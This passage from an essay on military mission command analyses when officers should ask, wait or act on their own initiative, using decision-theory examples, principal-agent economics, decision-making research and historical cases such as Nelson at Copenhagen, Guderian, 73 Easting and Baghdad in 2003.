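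NATO has not removed these national differences. The American manual implements a NATO agreement on the command of allied land forces, but Germany and Norway, both members, still differ. Plischke quotes Norwegian doctrine as calling for decentralised decisions "in the commander's spirit". The doctrine then mostly warns superiors against overly detailed orders. The German regulations contain more on the subordinate's own responsibility and require superiors to tolerate mistakes. Plischke, who trained as an officer in both countries, concludes that mission command has practical consequences in Germany but remains a general philosophy in Norway. He admits that his own career has shaped this judgement.

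British officers learn a check much like the German one. The last question in their standard mission analysis is whether the situation has changed. On The Forge's reading, Australian doctrine allows no deviation. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Stahel warns that an army that imports a foreign idea filters it through its own culture and ends up with a hybrid at best. An officer serving under an allied commander should therefore find out before the operation what that commander means by mission command.

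### When the intent is ambiguous

All of these rules refer the subordinate to his commander's intent, which doesn't help much if the intent is unclear. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* says it is extremely rare to find two Marines with the same view of what a commander's intent is. Two Marines are even less likely to agree on what a badly written intent means.

Suppose a battalion commander's intent is to delay the enemy and keep the battalion strong enough to counterattack the next day. He orders a company to hold a village until 6 p.m. At 4 p.m. the enemy attacks in greater strength than expected, and the company might lose half its men if it stays. It should stay if the delay matters more than the counterattack, and withdraw if it doesn't. The commander wanted both, so the counterfactual test doesn't settle which the company should do.

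The key tasks in an American commander's intent give some guidance. If one of them is to hold the village until engineers have blown the bridge behind it, the company commander knows what his losses are for. Once the bridge is down, he has a strong argument for leaving, whatever the time.

Without such a clue, the task itself is the best evidence of the battalion commander's priorities. He wanted both delay and a strong battalion, and he still chose 6 p.m. The company commander should normally respect that choice, unless the likely losses are far greater than the battalion commander could have had in mind. If they are, the company commander no longer faces the trade-off his commander made, and the case that the situation has fundamentally changed is much stronger.

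### When two commanders' intents conflict

A company commander works under the intent of both his battalion commander and his brigade commander. The U.S. Army expects each intent to fit within the intent two levels up, so the two shouldn't conflict when the commanders write them, but they can start to conflict during the fighting.

Suppose a brigade commander wants to capture a bridge intact. To help him, a battalion commander decides to destroy the enemy force defending it, and orders one company to block the enemy's retreat. The company commander then sees enemy engineers fixing explosives to the bridge. If he leaves his blocking position, he can probably stop them and serve the brigade's intent, but the enemy force will escape, defeating the battalion's intent.

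The company commander can resolve this by applying the counterfactual test to his battalion commander, who is also bound by the brigade's intent. The battalion commander wanted to destroy the enemy in order to take the bridge, so he would hardly choose to destroy the enemy if the bridge were destroyed too. If there is no time to ask, the company should go to the bridge. This is one reason officers need to know the intent two levels up. If the company commander knew only the battalion's intent, he could not tell that the enemy's escape was the lesser loss.

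The answer changes if the battalion commander already knows about the explosives. He may have arranged for another unit to deal with them, and he may be relying on the company to hold off enemy reinforcements in the meantime. A company commander who goes to the bridge anyway is overruling a decision that his superior made knowing about the explosives. The German test doesn't support him, and neither does the American rule, since he has no new situation to adjust to. He can object, but he has to keep blocking the reinforcements.

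### When a better opportunity lies outside the assigned area

The American and German rules differ most on opportunities outside a unit's own area. For example, the commander of a company guarding a brigade's left flank might see an undefended ridge in the neighbouring brigade's area from which he could fire into the rear of the enemy's main position.

The American rule lets the subordinate consider taking the ridge, since a golden opportunity is a recognised reason to leave the plan. He has to judge whether the ridge is worth leaving the flank open, and whether taking it would serve his commander's intent. The German rule is harder to apply, because Sonnenberger treats a fundamental change of situation and the counterfactual test as the same thing, and here they may give different answers. The basis for the mission remains, since the brigade still has a flank to guard, but the brigade commander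 might well have sent the company to the ridge if he had known about it.

It makes sense to count an opportunity as a fundamental change in the situation only if it would change the course of the whole operation, particularly when the assigned task still matters to someone else. One could argue that the ridge does change the situation, because every mission assumes there is no better use for the unit. But then any improvement on the plan would count, and the word "fundamental" would lose its meaning.

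Crossing the boundary is also dangerous, because commanders use boundaries partly to keep units out of each other's fire, and the neighbouring brigade may have planned to shell the ridge. Checkpoints and phase lines help only if the company commander can reach the neighbour to say where he is going. If he can reach him, he might send one platoon to the ridge and keep the rest of the company on the flank. If he has no platoon to spare, he should stay where he is and tell the neighbour about the ridge, since the neighbour may have troops closer to it and knows where his own shells will land.

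## Whether to ask, wait or act when time is short

A company commander who sees an undefended ridge can radio for permission to take it, but the enemy may occupy it before he gets an answer. If he goes without asking, he may do harm that a radio call would have prevented.

### The urgency rule

The U.S. Army bases the choice mainly on urgency. If there is time, the subordinate tries to tell his commander what has changed and what he recommends. The commander can then work out what this means for the rest of the force and get other units to support the subordinate. If the subordinate can't reach his commander, or would miss a fleeting opportunity by stopping to ask, he must depart from his orders without asking. If he is unsure whether there is time to ask, he should act, as long as he can do so within his commander's intent.

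Under the German rule, by contrast, an officer who is unsure whether he can wait has not yet met the conditions for changing his mission.

The US Army prefers action because, it warns, waiting for perfect intelligence and synchronisation may increase the risk or close the window of opportunity. But it also tells commanders not to gamble, which it defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. An officer who moves onto a ridge he knows is empty, without knowing how long it will stay empty, is accepting a risk. He would be gambling if he had no idea what was on the ridge, even if time were short.

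### An undefended bridge

Suppose a company commander has orders to hold a crossroads and finds an undefended bridge nearby. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that seizing it would serve his commander's intent. On an arbitrary scale of value where staying at the crossroads counts as zero, the operation gains 10 if seizing the bridge serves that intent and loses 8 if it doesn't, perhaps because the brigade commander wants the enemy to retreat across it. Either way, leaving the crossroads without warning subtracts another 2, because the company is no longer synchronised with other units.

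Seizing the bridge immediately is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 − 2 = 2.6.

Now suppose he asks first, and that his commander knows enough to give the right answer. If the answer is no, the company stays where it is and loses nothing. If the answer is yes, the company takes the bridge, provided it is still open, and the neighbouring units have time to adjust, which removes the cost of 2. Let q be the chance that the bridge is still open when a correct reply arrives and the neighbours can adjust. Asking is then worth

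0.7 × 10 × q = 7q.

Asking is better when 7q is more than 2.6, which means when q is above about 0.37. The officer should therefore ask even if doing so is somewhat more likely than not to lose him the bridge, because the reply removes an expected loss of 2.4 from seizing a bridge that the commander wanted left alone, and another 2 from surprising the neighbours.

The threshold depends heavily on how sure the officer is about the intent:

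| Chance that seizing the bridge serves the intent | Value of acting now | Ask first if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 0.69 |

An officer with a dead radio who is 50 per cent sure should stay at the crossroads, because acting alone is worse than doing nothing at that level of confidence. Acting without asking makes sense only if he is at least about 56 per cent sure.

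The example also shows that the Army's advice, "if in doubt, act", suits an officer who is confident about the intent and doubts only whether he has time. An officer who has no idea how long the bridge will stay open might treat q as one half. Acting then beats asking only if he is at least 77 per cent sure that the bridge serves the intent. Such confidence can be misplaced, and if he read the intent correctly only as often as the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study, acting without asking would be worth less than staying put.

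Real officers are unlikely to have numbers like these. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, a Swedish paper on tactical decisions, Thunholm (2000) argues that officers usually lack the experience and knowledge to express their uncertainty as probabilities. He has a point, because few people under fire could tell a 60 per cent chance from an 80 per cent one, and in the table that difference moves the threshold from 0.13 to 0.55. The example is better suited to a classroom, where officers can change one number at a time and see whether their answer changes.

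The officer could also wait and send scouts to the bridge. Even if they could settle whether seizing it served the intent, waiting would be worth at most 5.6 multiplied by the chance that the bridge was still open when they returned. That is less than the value of asking with the same delay, because the neighbours still get no warning. Scouts also can't settle every doubt, since they can report that the bridge will bear tanks but can't discover that the brigade commander wants the enemy to use it. Waiting makes sense when the officer's doubts are about the ground or the enemy, and asking when they are about his commander's plans.

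### Announcing an action and going ahead

The U.S. Army wants subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it without waiting for permission, unless their commander specifically refuses. The company commander would radio "I am moving to seize the bridge" and set off immediately.

Suppose there is an even chance that his message and any reply get through before the company is committed. If they do, the brigade commander can stop a mistaken seizure, and the neighbours can adjust. The company still reaches the bridge without delay whenever seizing it is right. The expected value is then

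0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × (0.3 × 8) − 0.5 × 2 = 4.8.

Announcing is clearly better than acting silently, which is worth 2.6, or asking with the same even chance of a timely reply, which is worth 3.5.

The advantage of announcing depends on how long the company can still turn back. The brigade commander has an hour to object if the bridge is an hour's march away, but if it is five minutes away, his objection will probably arrive after the shooting has started, and announcing is little better than acting silently. When the bridge is likely to stay open for several hours, the officer does better to ask and wait. He could also move to the last covered position before the bridge and wait there, which would shorten the delay and still let him turn back.

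Turning back doesn't help if the harm happens while the company is away from the crossroads. If another battalion's supply trucks are about to drive through the crossroads, they may run into the enemy before the company can return. An officer in that position should leave part of his company behind or get an answer before he moves.

An announcement also has to reach the commander. If the brigade's radio operator writes it down and nobody passes it on, the officer may mistake silence for consent. He can reduce this risk by asking for an acknowledgement, which takes much less time than a decision.

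### What the commander gains by delegating

Economists, beginning with Bengt Holmström in the 1970s, have studied the same problem from the superior's side. In their work, a "principal" decides how much freedom to give an "agent" who knows more but wants something slightly different.

In a hypothetical case, an enemy force may cross a river anywhere along a 10-kilometre stretch, with every point equally likely. A brigade commander wants one of his companies as close as possible to the crossing. His loss is the square of the company's distance from the crossing in kilometres, so being twice as far away is four times as bad.

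If he has to give a fixed order in advance, he should send the company to the middle. Because headquarters can't see where the crossing point is, his average loss is then the variance of that point, σ², which is about 8.3 here.

The company commander can see where the enemy is heading, but he would rather be one kilometre north of the crossing, where the ground gives his men more cover. If he chooses the position himself, he is always one kilometre off, and the loss is the square of his bias, b² = 1. The brigade commander does better to let him choose as long as b² is smaller than σ², which in this example means a bias of less than about 2.9 kilometres.

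Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to leave a decision to a better informed agent than to rely on the agent's reports, unless their interests differ too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. By this reasoning, the brigade commander would usually do better to let his subordinate decide than to ask him where the enemy is heading and then give the order himself.

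The company commander at the river can use his report to get the position he wants. If headquarters believed him, he would report a crossing one kilometre too far north. Headquarters would learn to subtract a kilometre, he would add another, and his exact reports would soon be worthless. Only vague reports stay believable, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 model that Dessein built on. Here, the company commander can credibly say only whether the enemy will cross in the southernmost 3 kilometres or the remaining 7. If headquarters sends him to the middle of whichever stretch he names, he has no reason to lie. The average loss is then about 3.1, much lower than under the fixed order but about three times the loss from letting him choose.

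This argument matters less when an army's officers want what their commander wants, because their reports are honest and the only drawback of asking is the delay. It matters more when an officer badly wants to protect his company or build his reputation, although a very large bias is also a reason not to let him decide.

It also applies less well to a yes-or-no choice such as whether to seize a bridge. *Accept or Reject*, an economics paper on approving projects, finds that asking and delegating can produce the same outcome when the superior has no information of his own. The agent words his recommendation so that the superior approves whatever the agent would have chosen anyway. Asking a brigade commander who knows nothing relevant about the bridge therefore only adds delay. The reason to ask him is that he may know about the brigade's other plans, not that he is senior.

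The basic model leaves out two problems that matter to an officer in the field. He may misjudge what he sees, and his move may disrupt other units. The following extension is only an illustration, not an established result. Let s² be the variance of his observation error and c the cost of poor coordination. If he takes what he sees at face value, departing from the order pays when

b² + s² + c < σ².

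Suppose the company commander's estimate of the crossing point is typically off by one kilometre, so s² is 1, and the penalty for moving without warning is 2. The left side is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is below 8.3, so he should leave the ordered position. If a drone lets headquarters narrow the crossing to a 5-kilometre stretch before it gives the order, σ² falls to about 2.1, and he should stay where the order puts him. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) proposes using AI to condense reports and guidance, which could have a similar effect and could also raise q.

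Even a high coordination cost may not require central control, because the officer can sometimes reduce it himself. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models a company whose division managers each know their own market. When coordination matters more, the managers communicate better with one another but worse with headquarters. Letting them decide can therefore be better than central control even when coordination is extremely important. Similarly, the officer at the crossroads could radio the neighbouring battalion directly and remove much of the cost of 2 without waiting for the brigade commander.

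Dessein found that a principal who keeps a veto usually ends up worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to count against announcing an action and going ahead, since that leaves the commander a veto. But a brigade commander often knows things about neighbouring units that the officer at the bridge can't. The commander should use his veto when he knows of a reason to stop the move, not when he would merely have done it differently.

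### How experienced people decide quickly

Under time pressure, experienced people rarely compare options. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the U.S. Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described at least one difficult incident from beginning to end. The researchers rebuilt the timeline and looked for every point at which the commander could have acted differently.

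The researchers found 156 decision points in 32 incidents. The commanders made about 78 per cent of these decisions in less than a minute. In 127 cases, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. He compared options in only 18 cases, or less than 12 per cent, and in the other 11 he had to invent a new response. Most commanders didn't think they had made decisions. Sometimes the researchers had to suggest an alternative before a commander could see that there had been one.

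Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander matches what he sees to a type of situation he knows, which brings to mind an action. At a chemical plant fire, for example, one commander saw that nearby storage tanks could explode, so he cooled them with water before using foam to smother the burning chemicals. A novice might have started with the foam. The commander watched the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks to judge when it was safe to switch.

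The interviews may exaggerate how little the commanders deliberated, since people can forget options they briefly considered. The researchers guarded against this by first probing for comparisons between options and accepting another explanation only if they found none. But they did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. They also did not assess whether the commanders decided well, and some of the incidents included errors of judgement.

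Military evidence is similar. *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) cites an earlier study of a command exercise that classed 60 per cent of decision strategies as recognition-primed and only 2 per cent as the classical method of generating and comparing options.

*Police Perfection*, a study of 96 police officers, found that the 40 with military experience took about seven seconds longer than the others to assess a situation but nearly six seconds less to decide. This fits the idea that most of the work of making a decision is understanding the situation. But the officers without military experience had served almost nine years longer in the police, so military training may not explain the difference.

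### Experiments with officers

Armies have traditionally taught a slower method. Thunholm, a Swedish officer and psychologist, describes a 21-step Swedish army procedure in which a staff officer worked out at least two things the enemy might do and three plans of his own, then compared the plans. Thunholm proposed an alternative called Planning Under Time-pressure. The officer develops one credible plan, tests it by imagining how the fight would unfold, and fixes whatever goes wrong. Thunholm assumed that an acceptable plan now is better than a superior plan that may be out of date by the time it is ready.

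Thunholm (2006), in *The Planning Under Time pressure model*, reports two experiments that compared the methods. Officers using the new method decided significantly faster. Their plans were on average as good in the first experiment and better in the second, and the officers were more confident in them. The results support planning with a single option, but Thunholm was testing his own method, and his presentation gives no sample sizes. *Rethinking Military Planning* reports that Sweden still uses the method, mainly at lower tactical levels.

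In the same experiments, 90 per cent of participants committed to a plan earlier than was correct under the model. An officer may likewise decide what to do about the bridge before he considers radioing to ask.

Junior officers often lack the experience on which recognition depends, so Banks and colleagues tried giving them a simple rule. They asked six instructors at the British Army's Infantry Battle School to judge 32 versions of a mission to secure a road junction for a convoy. Three facts were enough to predict about 80 per cent of the instructors' choices between attacking, defending, withdrawing and calling for outside fire:

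- whether the platoon had a good approach
- how strong the enemy was
- whether civilians were present

The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 58 officer cadets and junior officers, who had served for about a year and a half on average and had no operational experience. One group learned the rule in a two-hour session, and the other used the standard army method. The two groups' answers were about equally close to the instructors'. Those using the rule found the task less mentally demanding but did not feel less rushed.

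The trial shows that officers can learn such a rule quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the rule is good. The researchers built the rule from the instructors' judgements and then used them to score the officers, so a mistake shared by the instructors would have counted as a correct answer. The test scenarios also came from the 32 used to build the rule. With only 58 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy, and the difference in mental demand only just reached statistical significance. The rule also omits neighbouring units, which an officer needs to consider before departing from his orders.

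More information doesn't always help a commander who is short of time. Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, studied 29 senior Israeli Air Force commanders in 74 simulated air attacks. The commanders had to send aircraft to intercept intruders, with complete or incomplete information and with or without time pressure. Time pressure usually hurt their performance, and complete information usually improved it. But field commanders, unlike the top strategic commanders, did no better with complete information when they were short of time. They also changed their earlier decisions more often.

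An officer who waits until the last moment for more information may have too little time left to act on it. Before waiting, he should decide what he is waiting for, such as a report on whether a bridge is mined, and when he will act without it.

None of these experiments gave officers a choice between asking and acting, so they provide little evidence about whether officers make that choice well. Researchers could test this directly by putting officers in the bridge scenario, varying how long the bridge stays open and how quickly headquarters replies, and checking whether officers ask more often when asking is worth more.

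### When fast recognition misleads

Recognition works only if the situation resembles ones the officer knows. The study by Klein and colleagues included a huge fire at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain. The local firefighters had never faced anything like it. Recognition accounted for only 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere in the study. Many of the other 12 decisions at the fire came out of group discussions lasting hours, and the firefighters eventually called in consultants.

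The greater danger is that an unfamiliar situation looks familiar. One firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at the back, where the fire seemed to be coming from. The water had little effect, and the room grew intensely hot and very quiet. He didn't understand why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought his experience, which had misled him at first, had helped him notice that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together.

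A fire commander expects to see white smoke soon after water reaches the source of a fire, and if none appears within half a minute, he starts to doubt that he has found the source. Officers get less help from such warnings, and one who misreads his commander's intent may not find out until the battle is over. Few officers will have departed from their orders in combat often enough to learn from their mistakes, and the enemy may make a trap look like an opportunity.

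An officer also can't detect desynchronisation by recognition, because nothing he sees at the bridge shows that another battalion is relying on the crossroads. He should therefore deliberately check who is counting on him to stay, even if he does everything else by instinct.

He may have time for that even when he feels rushed. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, a study of elite chess players in competition, found that they were good at both careful thought and quick judgement, and used their time strategically when it was short. Chess players can see the whole board, so the finding may not carry over to war. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* found that people's slower decisions tended to be worse. But people take longer over harder problems, so this doesn't show that they would have done better by thinking less.

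## Historical deviations that served the commander's purpose

Armies often teach initiative through stories of officers who departed from their orders and won. Five of the best known are Nelson at Copenhagen in 1801, Guderian's advance from Sedan in 1940, McMaster's tank attack in Iraq in 1991, Perkins's decision to stay in Baghdad in 2003, and a Swedish-led battalion in Bosnia in 1993 and 1994. These cases show what each officer knew, how long he had to decide and whether he could have asked first. But they are famous because they succeeded, so a reader can't tell from them how often departing from orders works. Several of the officers also had more permission than the popular versions suggest.

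| Officer | What he was supposed to do | Could he ask first? | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | Break off the battle | Not in time | Deviated |
| Guderian | Halt so the infantry could catch up | Yes, by telephone and in person | Won permission, then stretched it |
| McMaster | Stop at a line on the map | Yes, by radio | Deviated and reported it at once |
| Perkins | Probably leave the city the same day | Yes, by radio | Asked to stay, and his superiors agreed |
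| Henricsson (Bosnia) | Keep to UN rules and his government's instructions | Yes, but he avoided it | Deviated from both |

### Nelson at Copenhagen, 1801

In 1801 Britain sent a fleet to the Baltic to break up a league of northern powers led by Tsar Paul of Russia, who had detained British merchant ships. The fleet attacked Denmark first because, as History Home explains, it was the closest member and the easiest target. Admiral Sir Hyde Parker commanded the fleet, but his second-in-command, Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson, had planned the attack and led it on 2 April with twelve of the larger warships. Parker waited a few miles to the north with the rest.

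Nelson's line was short from the start because two of his ships ran aground and a third could not get round a shoal. The fighting began just after ten, and about three hours later Parker hoisted signal number 39, the order to leave off action.

Parker could see ships in trouble but not how close the Danes were to collapse. Within an hour of the signal, most of the Danish line had stopped firing. Nelson had no practical way to explain the situation to Parker before deciding whether to withdraw or fight on, because flags carried only ready-made messages and a boat would have taken too long.

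The naval historian Mahan (1897) argued in *The Life of Nelson, Vol. II* that withdrawal would have turned a probable victory into a disaster. Damaged ships would have had to pass through difficult channels under the guns of an enemy encouraged by their retreat. Mahan worshipped Nelson, but events later that day support his argument. When Nelson moved his ships out under a truce, several ran aground within range of the Danish guns.

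According to legend, Nelson put a telescope to his blind eye and said he could not see the signal. Standpoint's *Blind Ambition* (2012), a review of John Sugden's biography, reports that three people who stood near Nelson left early accounts, none of which mentioned the blind eye. A fourth, unnamed informant quoted him as saying that he had only one eye and that it was on the enemy. The telescope appears only in a later version that one of the first three, Colonel William Stewart, supplied for a book published in 1809. Sugden thinks that Nelson probably did joke about his eye, and that whether to believe the telescope story depends on how far one trusts Stewart.

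What Nelson did with his own flags matters more than the joke. By Stewart's account, he had the signal acknowledged but not repeated to his ships. He then asked whether his own signal for close action was still up and told the lieutenant to keep it flying, so nobody on his flagship could have thought he had missed the order.

According to another old story, Parker meant the signal as permission, so that Nelson could retreat without disgrace if he needed to. If so, Nelson did not disobey him. But the flags did not distinguish permission from an order, and Captain Edward Riou, who led the smaller ships, took them as an order. He was turning away when a Danish shot killed him. In his official report, which The Gazette printed, Nelson leaves out the signal and attributes the heavy fire on Riou to the absence of the three missing ships.

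Nelson therefore deviated, and his decision fares differently under two of the German tests. The lawyer in the Crimea trial held that a superior's refusal stands until the facts change. Little had changed at Copenhagen between Parker's signal and Nelson's decision to ignore it, so Nelson would have done badly on that argument. He does better on the counterfactual test, because Parker wanted the Danish line beaten and would hardly have recalled the squadron if he had known it was an hour from success.

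The Danes fought hard. Their flagship lost 270 of its 336 men killed or wounded, and the list printed with Nelson's report adds up to about 875 British casualties, excluding officers. Nelson was also lucky, or at least quick, in how the battle ended. A large shore battery was still in action and some of his ships badly needed rescue when he wrote to the Danish Crown Prince that he would have to burn the floating batteries he had taken, with their crews aboard, unless the Danes stopped firing. The prince agreed to a truce, which let Nelson get his ships away.

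Parker warmly praised Nelson's zeal in his dispatch, according to the copy sold by Christie's. The government made Nelson a viscount and soon gave him Parker's command.

Neither admiral knew that conspirators had murdered Tsar Paul, the main force behind the league, nine days before the battle. Times Higher Education's *Why Nelson should have deployed his good eye* (2001) calls the battle a tragic error for that reason and blames slow intelligence. Even Mahan concedes that the Danes might not have come to terms if Paul had lived. This counts against the decision to fight at Copenhagen, which Parker and the government shared, but has little bearing on whether Nelson should have stopped halfway through.

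### Guderian's advance from Sedan, 1940

General Heinz Guderian's armoured corps crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May 1940. The next day he turned two of his three armoured divisions west, towards the Channel, and left the third to guard the bridgehead's southern side. The German plan was to cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. By his own account, Guderian had no orders for what to do once he was across, so turning west was within the latitude he already had.

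Guderian's superiors wanted him to wait for the infantry, because every mile he advanced lengthened an open flank that the French could attack. But the French front was already giving way. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes how the commander of the French Ninth Army ordered a withdrawal from the Meuse that soon became a rout. On 15 May Guderian's men intercepted an order from the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, demanding that the torrent of German tanks finally be stopped. Guderian took it to mean that the French had little left to stop him with but might recover if he gave them a few days.

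That night Guderian's immediate superior, Ewald von Kleist, told him to halt and consolidate. After a heated argument, Kleist gave way. Guderian later wrote that he got another twenty-four hours, on the grounds that the infantry would need more room in the bridgehead.

By the evening of 16 May, Guderian was about 55 miles from Sedan. Kleist flew in the next morning and reprimanded him for disobedience. Guderian offered to resign, and Kleist accepted. That afternoon General Wilhelm List arrived on behalf of the army group commander, Gerd von Rundstedt, and told Guderian he was keeping his job. The halt order would stand because it came from the high command. But List allowed a "reconnaissance in force", meaning an advance strong enough to fight for information, so long as the corps headquarters stayed where it was.

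List offered Guderian the label, with Rundstedt's approval, though people often say Guderian invented it to fool his superiors. Guderian then interpreted it very broadly. He sent much of his corps forward and ran a telephone cable from his headquarters to a forward post so that the high command's radio monitors could not listen to his orders. The documents listed at the back of his memoirs, *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten* (Guderian, 1960), include formal corps orders for 17, 18, 19 and 20 May. A corps that was only scouting is unlikely to have needed new orders every day. The high command lifted the halt on 18 May, and two days later his tanks reached the Channel coast, trapping the Allied armies to the north.

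Guderian also contributed to the legend by claiming in his memoirs that he alone made every decision between the Meuse and the sea. But the same book records that Kleist let him continue the advance for another twenty-four hours and that List later permitted a reconnaissance in force.

Most of the advance was therefore permitted, if grudgingly. Where Guderian went beyond his permission, the German rule doesn't justify his actions. He could reach Kleist by telephone, and Kleist knew about the French collapse and still wanted to halt. Guderian also laid a cable to hide his deviation from the high command instead of reporting it. He had a better case on the operation's purpose, since a halt of several days might have let the Allies in Belgium escape. But his superiors disagreed with him about the risk, and they were entitled to decide.

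Guderian's success owed a great deal to French weakness. Kleist's fear for the flank was reasonable, and on 17 May a new French armoured division under Charles de Gaulle did attack it, near Montcornet. The division was incomplete and attacked without enough support, and the Germans drove it off. A French army with a strong reserve in the right place could have cut Guderian off from his fuel. He had good evidence that no such reserve existed, but he couldn't have been certain.

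### McMaster at 73 Easting, 1991

On 26 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Captain H.R. McMaster commanded Eagle Troop, which had about 140 soldiers, nine tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles. His regiment was moving ahead of an American corps to find the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, and hold them in place until heavier divisions arrived. The desert had almost no landmarks, so commanders used north–south grid lines, called eastings, to set how far units could advance.

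The limit moved throughout the day. In *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting*, published in The Strategy Bridge twenty-five years after the battle, McMaster wrote that the corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, first stopped the regiment at the 60 Easting, then extended the limit to the 70 when bad weather delayed the division that was due to take over. In the *Transcript of Taped Interview with Officers of E Trp 2/2 ACR* (1991), recorded five days after the battle, McMaster recalled that the troop was let forward in stages, to the 62 Easting, then the 67, then the 70, and called it a "lurching kind of thing".

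Franks had also told the regiment not to become decisively engaged, meaning so caught up in a fight that it could not break away. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a team reconstruct the battle on the ground a few weeks later. The team recorded that the regiment's intelligence officer had expected the main Iraqi defences near the 73 Easting. If he had been right, a limit at the 70 Easting would have kept the regiment just short of them.

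Eagle Troop was at the 70 Easting when it came over a slight rise in a sandstorm and found Iraqi tanks dug in about 1,400 metres away. The nine American tanks destroyed everything within range in about a minute and kept going. Lieutenant John Gifford then radioed from the command post to remind McMaster that the 70 Easting was his limit. McMaster writes in *Battle of 73 Easting* that he answered, "I can't stop. We're still in contact. Tell them I'm sorry."

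Gifford passed this on to the squadron headquarters. Major Douglas Macgregor, the squadron's operations officer, was already forward with the tanks and agreed with the decision. The troop drove on for almost four kilometres and halted just short of the 74 Easting. (The accounts disagree by about ten minutes on when the fighting began, but they all have it lasting 23 minutes.)

The opportunity lasted only minutes. A reserve of about eighteen Iraqi tanks was parked two or three kilometres behind the front line. The Iraqi commander, a major who had trained in the United States, did not know he was under attack until a soldier ran into his bunker shouting about tanks. He ordered the reserve to form a second line, and the Americans reached it as its tanks were starting to move. If McMaster had stopped at the 70 Easting to wait for a decision, he would have been stationary while the enemy organised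 in front of him.

This was a small deviation. McMaster kept to his task and its purpose but crossed a line that his superiors had drawn before anyone knew what was on it. He also announced what he was doing and carried on, as the U.S. Army now prefers. His regimental commander, Colonel Don Holder, was the main author of the Army's 1986 field manual and had told his officers in training that junior leaders in contact with the enemy would have to make important decisions quickly. It is harder to say whether McMaster also broke the instruction about decisive engagement. McMaster was in the middle of the Iraqi position by the time Gifford called, and halting there might have made it harder to get away. Franks later called the regiment's action a classic.

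Eagle Troop did fall out of sync with the units on its flanks. Iron Troop, to the south, belonged to another squadron, which had halted it without knowing about the fight. When Eagle Troop stopped, Iron Troop was more than five kilometres behind, and its gunners could easily have mistaken vehicles that far forward for Iraqi ones. American rocket artillery had nearly fired on Eagle Troop that same afternoon, after sensors identified it as an enemy force, but fire support officers stopped the mission. McMaster's officers got onto Iron Troop's radio frequency to explain where they were, and one of his lieutenants told the troop not to fire south of a set compass bearing. It helped that Iron Troop's commander had been McMaster's roommate at West Point. To the north, scouts sent to close a gap with Ghost Troop ran into Iraqi tanks that nobody had spotted, and destroyed them at close range.

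The Iraqis had placed their front line well, behind the rise, where they could surprise anyone coming over it. But they also made serious mistakes. Mounds of loose earth gave away each tank's position, and McMaster thought the vehicles further back could not shoot beyond 600 to 800 metres. The Iraqis' first shots at his tank missed. The storm hid his approach from the Iraqis, who had lost their scouts that morning, but it also grounded most of the American helicopters.

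Equipment and training mattered more than luck, however. The Americans had thermal sights, laser rangefinders and guns that stayed on target while the tank was moving, and the crews had practised the same drills for months. McMaster cites a 1996 study in which Stephen Biddle attributed the one-sided result to skill and technology together. McMaster's troop took no casualties, but Iraqi fire killed the gunner of a Bradley in Ghost Troop.

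### Perkins in Baghdad, 2003

On 5 April 2003, during the American invasion of Iraq, an armoured battalion drove through the south-west of Baghdad to the airport. Two days later Colonel David Perkins led most of his brigade into the centre of the city. His superiors had approved a second raid, and accounts differ on how far into the city the corps commander, Lieutenant General William Wallace, expected it to go. But the plan did not commit the brigade to staying overnight.

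Perkins thought leaving would waste the attack. The Iraqi information minister was telling reporters there were no Americans in Baghdad, and he could keep saying so if the brigade drove out again. Any later force would also have to fight its way up the same road. Before setting out, Perkins had told his battalion commanders to prepare to stay if they could hold good ground in the centre and keep the road behind them open for supplies.

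His tanks reached the government district that morning with little difficulty, so the raid he had been ordered to make was still possible and still useful. But a much better result now seemed within reach, which makes this a clear example of the American "golden opportunity". His departure from the order would have been harder to justify under the German rule.

He had to decide while the tanks still had enough fuel for the drive out, and their engines burned fuel even when the tanks were standing still. He ordered the crews to switch the engines off, which gave him several more hours.

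The situation on the road behind him was much worse. An infantry battalion was holding three interchanges along it, and the soldiers at the southernmost were running short of ammunition. A supply column fought its way to them, losing two soldiers and several trucks. Meanwhile, an Iraqi missile hit the brigade's headquarters south of the city, killing three soldiers and two journalists. The staff had a replacement command post working within about an hour.

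Perkins was in radio contact with his division commander, Major General Buford Blount, throughout. He told Blount that he wanted to stay, Blount took it up with Wallace, and Wallace agreed.

Perkins used the latitude he had to create the option to stay, and then asked for approval, though popular versions often have him deciding alone. He risked little by asking, since he already held the ground and had saved enough fuel to wait for an answer. His position put some pressure on his superiors, because refusing him would have meant ordering a withdrawal down a road still under attack. But they could have refused, and they knew what they were agreeing to.

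Organised resistance in the capital collapsed over the next two days. Iraqi weakness explains much of the result. The defenders were numerous and often brave, but they attacked in small groups with little coordination, and they had not blocked the main road well enough to stop tanks. Perkins was also lucky that the supply column got through. Without it, he would probably have had to leave that evening with less fuel and the same fighters waiting along the road.

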